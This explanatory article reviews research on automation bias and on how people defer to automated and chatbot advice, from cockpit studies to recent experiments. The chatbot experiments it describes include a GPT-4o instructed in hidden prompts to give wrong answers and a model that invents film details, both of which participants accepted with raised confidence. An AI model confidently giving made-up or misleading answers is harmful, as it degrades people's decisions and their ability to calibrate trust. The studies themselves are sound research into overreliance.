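# Handing decisions to technology: whether people habitually defer to automated advice, and how products can exploit it

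## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

People hand decisions to technology when they let software suggest, rank or make a choice they could have made themselves. They do this with route planners, medical alerts, shopping assistants and chatbots. Researchers have studied the practice since the early 1980s, at first in control rooms and cockpits. In most of their experiments, a machine gives a recommendation and a person is free to follow or ignore it. The questions are how often people follow the advice, whether they follow it when it is wrong, and whether they would do better if they followed it less often.

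A driver crossing a city can look at the map on a phone and work out a route unaided. The driver can also ask the app for a route, look it over, and decide whether to take it. Many people just start the app and turn where it directs, without looking over the route. In a car that steers itself, the driver only has to watch and step in if something goes wrong.

A map is a tool that spares the driver some remembering and searching, but the driver still chooses the route. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce mental work while keeping control of the task. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, illustrate the limit of the idea with a calculator, which computes but does not decide what to compute. An AI assistant can often complete the whole task alone. So a chatbot is a tool when someone has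 it add up a column of expenses, but more than a tool when the same person asks it which of two jobs to take.

A route suggested by a navigation app is automated advice, meaning a recommendation, alert, ranking or answer that software produces for a person who remains free to ignore it. Adopting such advice in place of one's own judgement is deference, whether or not that is wise. A driver who no longer considers any alternative has gone further and delegated the choice, even though the screen looks the same.

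Monitoring is different again, because the system acts and the person's only job is to notice failure. Lee and See (2004) describe in *Trust in Automation* how the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening. An accident like this can happen without anyone considering and accepting a bad recommendation.

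### Where the vocabulary came from

The early worry was that people would be bad at monitoring machines. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers who thought human operators unreliable automated whatever they could. That left people the tasks nobody knew how to automate, plus the duty of watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect trouble. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Manual skill fades without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice just when the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge also wrote that the human monitor had been given "an impossible task," because the company installed the computer to do the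 job better than the operator, who therefore has no good standard for checking it.

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka shifted attention from how people monitor automated systems to how people make decisions with them. Their 1996 work concerned automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice and to discount, or fail to seek, contrary information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five later studies, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow wrong automated advice, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. Spell-checkers can lead to both errors. A writer may leave "form" where "from" should be because the spell-checker did not flag it, or accept a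 correction that wrongly changes a colleague's surname.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley extended the discussion to people who refuse automation. They distinguished the use of automation from misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped) and abuse (designers and managers automating a job without regard for what happens to the people doing it). They traced disuse mostly to false alarms. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. After 1997 it was harder to treat more suspicion of machines as a remedy without drawbacks.

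The current terms come from these. Overreliance is following automated advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Algorithm aversion, a narrower term, means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

These words all describe behaviour, which is separate from trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, noting that a person can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

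A bank adviser whose bonus depends on what the client buys has little reason to help the client tell good advice from bad, as Schemmer and colleagues observe. Steering means shaping advice so that the user's choice serves the provider or a paying third party. Most laboratory studies leave steering out and examine unintended errors in advice that isn't designed to sell anything.

### How researchers measure deference

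When the answer is a number, a common measure is the weight of advice. The person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone values a second-hand bicycle at 100 euros, an app values it at 160, and the person settles on 145. The weight of advice is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, because the person moved three quarters of the way towards the app's figure. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. People sometimes overshoot the advice, which gives a value above 1, or move away from it, which gives a value below 0. If the advice equals the first estimate, the measure is undefined because the denominator is zero.

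An average weight of 0.5 across a group can arise because everybody split the difference, or because half the group copied the advice and half ignored it. The formula also doesn't take the correct answer into account. Moving from 100 to 145 euros gives a weight of 0.75 whether the bicycle sells for 150 euros, in which case the advice greatly improved the estimate, or for 90, in which case it made the estimate worse.

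For yes-or-no questions Schemmer and colleagues bring the truth in. They keep the same order of first answer, advice and final answer, but count only the cases in which person and machine initially disagree, and compute two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

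A person who perfectly distinguished good advice from bad would score 1 on both measures. The measures count only disagreements because when a machine's advice matches what a person already thought, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on it. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older approach, which counts a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance even if the person would have been wrong anyway.

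Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the machine was right half the time. Among participants who saw only the machine's advice, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that participants switched to the machine's answer about 28% of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. They usually kept their own answer, and whether the machine was right made very little difference.

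Many reports use a cruder figure, the follow rate, which is the share of cases in which people adopt the advice. It means little unless the report states which cases it counts. Someone who consults an assistant on 40 of 100 questions and adopts its answer on 32 has a follow rate of 80% if only the consulted cases count, and 32% if all cases do. Both rates are correct, but the first makes the person look much more deferential.

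These measures may not fully carry over to ordinary life. In 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, because the measures require it. Outside the laboratory, people often see the machine's answer first and may never form their own, so the two-step design could well understate everyday deference.

### A hundred cases

On the same 100 yes-or-no cases, a person working alone might get 70 right and a machine 90. Nobody knows in advance which 10 of the machine's suggestions are wrong.

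A person who follows every suggestion gets 90 answers right but also accepts all 10 wrong suggestions, which is the worst possible result on any measure of overreliance. A more careful person might override 15 suggestions, including 5 of the 10 wrong ones and 10 of the 90 right ones. Acceptance of wrong advice then falls by half, but the score also falls to 85, from 80 right suggestions followed and 5 wrong ones corrected.

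| Way of deciding | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 10) | Right suggestions rejected (of 90) | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, without advice | – | – | 70 |
| Follow every suggestion | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Override 15 suggestions | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Override only the wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In a yes-or-no task, overriding a wrong suggestion adds one right answer and overriding a right suggestion removes one, so overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden suggestions are wrong. That is hard when right suggestions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, because the person has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. The careful person in the example rejects 50% of the wrong suggestions and 11% of the right ones, a ratio of 4.5. This takes real skill, but the person would still get more answers right by accepting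 every suggestion. If the machine were right 75% of the time, the ratio would only need to exceed three, and the same skill would give better results than accepting everything.

Disagreeing with the machine is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. If the person's mistakes and the machine's are independent, the two give different answers in 34 of the 100 cases, and the machine is right in 27 of those. They give the same answer in the other 66 even if the person never sees the machine's answer, so a high rate of agreement is not in itself a sign of deference.

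A cue that seems to separate good suggestions from bad may not do so. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that used photographs and specifications. Some of them also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Yet people who saw them agree followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change what people decided.

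*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging the people in the 100 cases. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by how each case turned out, so accepting a wrong suggestion always counts as a mistake. Strategy-graded reliance is judged by whether following the suggestion was sensible given what the person could know beforehand. Someone who always follows the machine that is right in 90 of 100 cases makes ten mistakes by the first standard and none by the second. A high rate of accepting wrong advice therefore does not by itself prove that people are relying on machines mistakenly. That also depends on how well they do alone, how well the machine does, and whether they could have spotted its errors.

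Whether they could have spotted the errors depends on the kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a machine's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow it when it does better than they do on average and never when it does worse. Systematic errors have a pattern that a person can learn. A driver who discovers that the route planner is slow to register closed roads can override it in those cases and follow it otherwise, doing better than either the app or the driver would alone.

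Skitka reports a study in which an automated aid improved people's overall performance, but they still relied on it too much. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aided students responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, and the unaided students to 83.68. However, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

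The calculation for the 100 cases only partly justifies this behavior, because it applies to a person who cannot tell good suggestions from bad. These students could have told them apart by looking at another part of the screen. Looking took attention they also needed for steering with a joystick, but they knew the information there was reliable, and most of the time they acted without checking it or went against it.

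Counting right answers treats every error as equally serious. If one of the machine's 10 wrong suggestions is a missed tumour, and each needless override leads only to a second scan, 85 right answers may be better than 90.

### Policy and habit

Two people can both score 90 by following every suggestion in the 100 cases. One has checked the machine's record, knows it is better than their own, and has found no way to spot its bad answers. The other presses "accept" without considering whether the machine is reliable. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) hold that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains, and they class failure to do so as disuse. Both people meet that standard, but the second does so only by luck.

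Deference to a machine is a policy when a person adopts it for a certain kind of case, for reasons they could state, and would give it up if those reasons failed. It is an unexamined habit when they repeat it without any such check. An observer can't tell the two apart from a single choice, but can see the difference when the machine gets worse, the stakes rise, the question falls outside what the machine handles well, or the provider begins to take money for placing one answer above another. Someone with a policy then has a reason to reconsider, while someone deferring out of habit goes on as before. Experimenters can test for this by varying the accuracy of the advice and checking whether people follow it more often when it is more accurate.

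Cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, is closer to the habit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in one instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system's processing for one's own judgement and learning. Either can arise without the other. For example, a person might use an excellent navigation app for years and rarely go wrong, but lose the ability to find the way without it.

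A policy of deferring to a machine also needs a track record to justify it, and there is one for routes and gauges. But people now also ask chatbots for advice about relationships and careers, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such questions have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner cannot look up how often it has been right.

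## Why do people accept automated advice without checking it?

Checking advice takes time and attention, so nobody checks everything. Suppose a driver asks an assistant whether a non-refundable $200 part fits an old car, and could check the answer in the manufacturer's catalogue. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and the catalogue would reveal 80% of its mistakes, checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 on average. A driver who would pay $2 to avoid checking is still better off doing it. If the assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time, checking saves an average of 80 cents, and the same driver is better off ordering the part right away.

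In general, a check is worth making when

chance of error × chance that a check finds it × loss from the error > cost of checking

The right-hand side stays the same however good the assistant is, while the left-hand side shrinks with the error rate. A person who reasons this way therefore checks a more reliable system less. At $2 a check, the driver should stop once the error rate drops below 1.25%. Over 1,000 such questions, the results look like this:

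| Assistant's error rate | Value of one check | Does the driver check? | Errors that get through | Cost of errors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.00 | Yes | 10 | $4,000 |
| 1.2% | $1.92 | No | 12 | $2,400 |
| 0.5% | $0.80 | No | 5 | $1,000 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1.2%, more errors get through than before because nobody is catching them. The driver still benefits overall by not having to check. But if a mechanic asks the questions and customers pay for the wrong parts, the mechanic saves the effort and the customers pay for two extra mistakes.

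Someone who stops checking also stops learning how often the assistant is wrong. If an update pushes the error rate back up to 5%, the driver finds out only when parts fail to fit, and some bad advice is never discovered. So an occasional check can be worthwhile even when its immediate benefit is less than its cost. A check is also worth more when the stakes are high. With an error rate of 0.5% and a possible loss of $20,000, it is worth $80.

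Hardly anyone does this arithmetic, and most of the explanations psychologists have proposed involve less deliberation. Many of the classic experiments are decades old, and newer research with AI supports some of their findings better than others.

### Attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the varying one. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed missed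 malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

So people could see the failures, but looked for them less when other work competed for their attention. This only partly fits the cost-benefit rule. Each check takes more attention away from other work when a person is busy, as the rule requires. But the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, which people had good reason to watch. The routine's unchanging reliability seems to have dulled their attention more than a good record did. A count of missed failures doesn't show whether people trusted the routine or had just stopped looking at it.

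In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey extended the attentional account from monitoring to advice, drawing on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), summarises their argument. Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automation, from automation bias, by which they meant following its advice without checking it independently. They explained both by how people divide limited attention, and found that people skip checking most when their mental load is high.

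Experiments on prescribing software count against the idea that people skip checking simply because they are overloaded. Students near the end of medical school prescribed drugs in a simulated system whose safety alerts were sometimes wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that interrupting them or giving them more complex cases did not increase the errors due to automation bias. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) notes that students who missed unflagged problems had a lower mental load than those who caught them. The low load may result from not checking, since a student who skips the reference book has less to think about. People may give a task less attention because the software seems to be handling it, even when they have attention to spare.

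Research on current AI hasn't settled whether time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that the bias is especially pronounced under time pressure. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence as ambiguous and suggests the effect depends on the task.

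### The aid in place of a search

People may also let the aid replace their own search for information. In the flight task from Skitka's NASA report, students with a computer aid did better overall than those without one, but they missed more of the events the aid failed to announce and followed most of its wrong directives. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment and reports that the unaided students did better, but this is true only for the events on which the computer failed. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none.

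Participants followed the computer without thinking it almost infallible. It announced 94% of events, but on average they estimated 81%. If it had missed as many events as they thought, checking the gauges would have been even more useful than it was, yet they mostly didn't check them or ignored the readings.

To find out whether people in the flight task had failed to check the gauges or had checked and dismissed them, Skitka ran three further studies with 200 students in all. The students read about an emergency in an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear plant, in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed. They learned how reliable each source was, then chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choices in the three studies were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. When shown both sources, students as a group did not favour the computer, and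 in the aeroplane scenario they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly failed to check the gauges.

A written scenario involves no searching or steering, so it cannot reproduce the lapse itself. The studies also point to a competing explanation for commission errors. In the car and nuclear scenarios, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, and students tended to follow the source that recommended acting. The computer in the flight task always recommended an action, so some people may have followed it just because they preferred acting to doing nothing.

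The medical students provide more direct evidence that people search less when they have an aid. Those who opened the drug references spent 34% of their time there if the software gave no alerts, 27% if its alerts were wrong and 18% if its alerts were right. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that 46% of those who opened a reference that contradicted a false alert obeyed the alert anyway. These students had the contrary information on the screen, which is hard to reconcile with Skitka's conclusion unless they only skimmed it. Some evidence suggests they did, since students who obeyed wrong alerts spent less of their time reading than those who made no error.

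Not all of this is due to the software. When the alerts were wrong, 46% missed a dangerous prescription despite opening the right reference, but so did 35% when there were no alerts.

### The effort of checking

Human factors researchers long believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined 40 studies from a search covering 1983 to 2015, six of them in health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically diagnostic ones where verification was complex. This suggests that difficulty can deter people from checking as much as a competing task can. But the pattern comes from comparing studies that used different tasks, and few of those studies tested their results statistically against a control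 group. The prescribing experiment varied complexity directly and found no effect on automation bias.

A larger and more recent experiment made some participants do extra work to disagree with automated advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had actually prepared by hand. The workers had to say whether the figure was correct. In one of the two conditions, they also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

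Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. The extra work therefore made people less likely to reject figures without making them less accurate, although counting only the errors they accepted would have made it look harmful.

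The experiment doesn't show whether these workers looked less carefully. The extra work came after they rejected a figure, so a worker who accepted a wrong one may have checked it, noticed the error, and let it pass to avoid finding the right number. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Suppose those rates are roughly the chance that a check catches an error. In the driver's case, where the advice is wrong 5% of the time and each error costs $200, a check is then worth $8.20 for the first kind of error and $3.10 for the last. People who know little about a subject gain the least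 from checking, although they depend most on the advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. This agrees with the older work, though a shortcut can be either a mistake or a sensible way to save effort.

### Trust from a run of right answers

Someone who has seen a system give many right answers has reason to expect another. Beck and colleagues tested whether a few early answers affect trust by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the remaining seven. The workers may have judged each table afresh, or held beliefs about AI that three examples could not change. Three suggestions is also a very short run compared with the 20 minutes it took for attention to lapse in the 1993 flight simulation.

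Some evidence supports the second reading. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week before the task. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so something else about the workers who favoured AI may explain their results. But whatever trust they had predated the task, so it did not depend on this system's record.

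Among Skitka's students, those who thought the computer gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44, but it is hard to tell whether distrust was the cause. Low trust may have made them check the directives. Or they may have checked for other reasons and found the mistakes, while the students who never checked had no reason to distrust the computer.

People's confidence in themselves also affects whether they accept automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites 1992 work by Lee and Moray in which people were more likely to go along with automation when they trusted it more than their own judgement. A person can reach that point just by losing confidence, even if the machine hasn't improved.

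### Fluent explanations

Unlike a warning light, a chatbot gives reasons in complete sentences, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that this makes its advice seem more credible. A chatbot also uses the same tone on every subject, so someone who has found it right about recipes may also trust its answer to a tax question, which they have no way of judging.

The best evidence comes from a large preregistered experiment (one whose plan was fixed in advance) that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) singles out in a review of recent work. The researchers varied three features of a language model's answers. Adding an explanation alone made people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources and when the explanations of wrong answers contained inconsistencies.

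In terms of the cost-benefit rule, an explanation makes readers think an error is less likely without changing the actual chance of one. A citation makes checking easier, and a visible contradiction makes readers think an error is more likely. Research with current AI adds the effect of explanations, which the cockpit studies could not have found because their aids gave short directives. The experiment varied whether the advice included an explanation, so it can't show how much a confident tone would affect readers without one.

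Fluent advice may also reduce the doubt that would normally prompt people to check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose and the work felt easier, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, they became more confident without justification. People who check advice only when they feel unsure would be misled by this added confidence.

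### Responsibility

People may check less because they feel that the machine has taken over the job. After the flight task, Skitka asked students whether the computer had let them off-load responsibility. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These associations are strong, but some students may have agreed as a way to explain errors they had already made.

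Shared responsibility does not seem to be the main reason people accept automated advice without checking it. People often put in less effort when they share a task, which would lead to more errors with a second person in the cockpit. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, each with a pilot and a co-pilot who were both responsible for monitoring. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the computer failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. The second person neither increased nor reduced either kind of error.

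Telling people they are accountable has not made much difference either. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In *Check the box!*, a more recent experiment on AI-based hiring, participants made responsible for the decision clicked on detailed information 14.5 times on average, compared with 12.5 in the control group. Participants warned that the system made errors clicked 22.1 times. Clicks varied so widely within groups of about 30 that neither difference from the control group is reliable, but the larger one fits the cost-benefit rule, because a warning makes people expect errors to be more likely.

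### Bias or economy of effort?

Alberdi (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make these errors and lead to the wrong remedy. If people skip checks because checking isn't worth it to them, training them to trust the advice less will achieve little. Making checks easier may not be enough if people misjudge the odds or fail to take in what they see.

One way to tell sensible effort-saving from habitual deference is to change the stakes, because people who are sensibly saving effort check more when errors matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers experiments on AI systems that explain their output, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four that found no bias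 used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. But experts also find checking easier and are better at spotting errors, so the comparison can't separate motivation from skill.

Beck and colleagues kept the task the same but offered some workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. Accuracy did not improve. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people accept advice to save effort, because the bonus was worth about 7.5 pence on average, on top of £1.95 for the task, and many workers may already have been doing their best.

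Another way is to change the error rate, and the results depend on how people learn about it. The students in Skitka's scenario study read the reliability figures and generally used them. Beck's workers did not respond to three wrong answers at the start, and people in the 1993 simulation became inattentive under constant reliability even though some of them had a poor automated routine. People seem to weigh reliability sensibly when they are told the figure, but to be much worse at learning it from experience. If so, much of what researchers call bias is a reasonable rule applied with a bad estimate of the risk, and chatbot users rarely have a good estimate for the question they are asking.

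Researchers can also remove the effort of checking. If people follow automated advice only to save effort, they should reject wrong advice once they have seen and understood the information that contradicts it. Skitka's scenarios came close to this condition, and the preference for the computer disappeared. The best evidence for a bias in favour of the machine comes from the medical students who opened the right reference and still followed the false alert. To test whether they were biased, an experimenter would have to ask them what the reference said before they chose. Bias would explain why students followed the alert if they could repeat what the reference said, while students who couldn't would have stopped reading too soon.

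## How often do people follow a chatbot that is wrong?

In one experiment, people could ask a chatbot for help with puzzles. They followed it on about 42% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready. The widely reported figure of 80% covers only those on which they asked for help. In most cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without the chatbot.

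### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. They adapted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) includes a puzzle of this kind: if three elves can wrap three toys in an hour, how many elves does it take to wrap six toys in two hours? The tempting answer is six, but the correct answer is three, because the same elves can wrap three more toys in the second hour.

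Some people worked alone. The others had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle, and could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People then typed in whatever answer they chose.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no chatbot.

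| Condition | Opened the chat | Followed the advice, if they opened it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot ready with the right answer | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot ready with a wrong answer | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, but only by 13 percentage points. Those with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without one. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of their puzzles came with wrong advice.

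### What the 80% counts

*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, a news article in The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure covers only the cases where they opened the chat, which they did on 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice. Across all of those puzzles, they followed the wrong advice about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

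A summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), by contrast, probably understates the effect of using the chatbot. It attributes a 25-point gain and a 15-point loss in accuracy to consulting the chatbot, but those figures cover everyone who had one, including people who didn't open it. In the second experiment, people who opened the chat at least twice and had no time limit got 80.0% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The unaided rate was 46.9%, although people who choose to use a chatbot may do better or worse alone than others.

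Even 42% overstates how often the chatbot changed an answer for the worse. Its wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 points, is a better measure of the harm. If wrong advice did harm only where people followed it, about a third of those who followed it (14 of every 42) would otherwise have been right.

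This is only an estimate, because Shaw and Nave, unlike Schemmer and colleagues, did not ask for an answer before people saw the advice.

The chatbot was also wrong far more often in the experiment than users would normally find it on such puzzles, and Shaw and Nave had to give it hidden instructions to produce the errors. Even so, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time averaged about 51% right answers, compared with 46% for people without one. If people behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, the chatbot would have to be wrong more than about 64% of the time to lower their scores.

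### Questions that few people can answer

People opened the chat less often for puzzles, which they could hope to solve, than for obscure facts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up an answer. People could always decline to answer, and the researchers counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know".

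In the first experiment, people could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to reply about 10% of the time. Later experiments instead used three recorded replies to each question. In the last experiment, the AI's reply appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. In the table, "at stake" means that people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

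| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
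| Study 4 (unrequested advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (unrequested advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With an AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". It made little difference whether they had asked for its answer. But when no money was at stake, people who could choose requested advice on more than five of the six questions on average, so they answered few questions without it. In Study 2, access to the AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

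Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accurately summarized these results for people with no money at stake. With money at stake, the AI roughly halved accuracy instead of cutting it to a third. Constantin also reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, the largest fall in any of the five experiments. In Study 2, only 17% of answers were "I don't know" even without AI, and Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that asking people to rate their confidence may have encouraged them to guess.

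The scoring makes the fall in accuracy hard to interpret. The researchers accepted "a car" as the answer to the question about the vehicle, which was a Toyota Aygo. Someone without AI could get the point with that vague guess, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" got nothing, although neither knew the model. Two of the AI's 18 recorded replies also contained an accepted answer (a green turtle and a team in white). A person who copied everything would therefore score between about 6% and 11%, depending on how they worded the answer about the team. People with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, so most of them were probably copying nearly everything.

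People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that its advice must have replaced some right answers. This is likely, although part of the drop could come from vague answers becoming specific. They also argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But nobody told the participants which model it was or how often it failed, and they got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that it was much worse than the assistants they might know. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to three newer models, which all failed on the vehicle question but often got the others right.

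These experiments show that people who would have said they didn't know will give an answer if an AI supplies one, and feel much surer of it than of their own guesses. The experiments can't be used to estimate how often chatbots mislead people about films.

### Money and time pressure

Having a small sum at stake made people slightly more careful, so low stakes may explain part of why people copy an AI's answers. In Study 2, people with money at stake asked the AI for help with an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for people with none at stake. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payments before every question, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In all three experiments with payments, money raised the accuracy of people with AI by five to seven points. It raised the accuracy of people without AI only in Study 2.

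Beck and colleagues, by contrast, found that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. A payment on every question, with a penalty for wrong answers, may give people a stronger reason to be careful than a small chance of a bonus.

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but less so if they had an AI. They found no sign of that difference in any of the three experiments. Money had a modest effect at most, with or without AI, and people with AI still answered almost everything. At the rates in Study 2, this would lose someone with AI about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for someone without it.

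In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of the chatbot.

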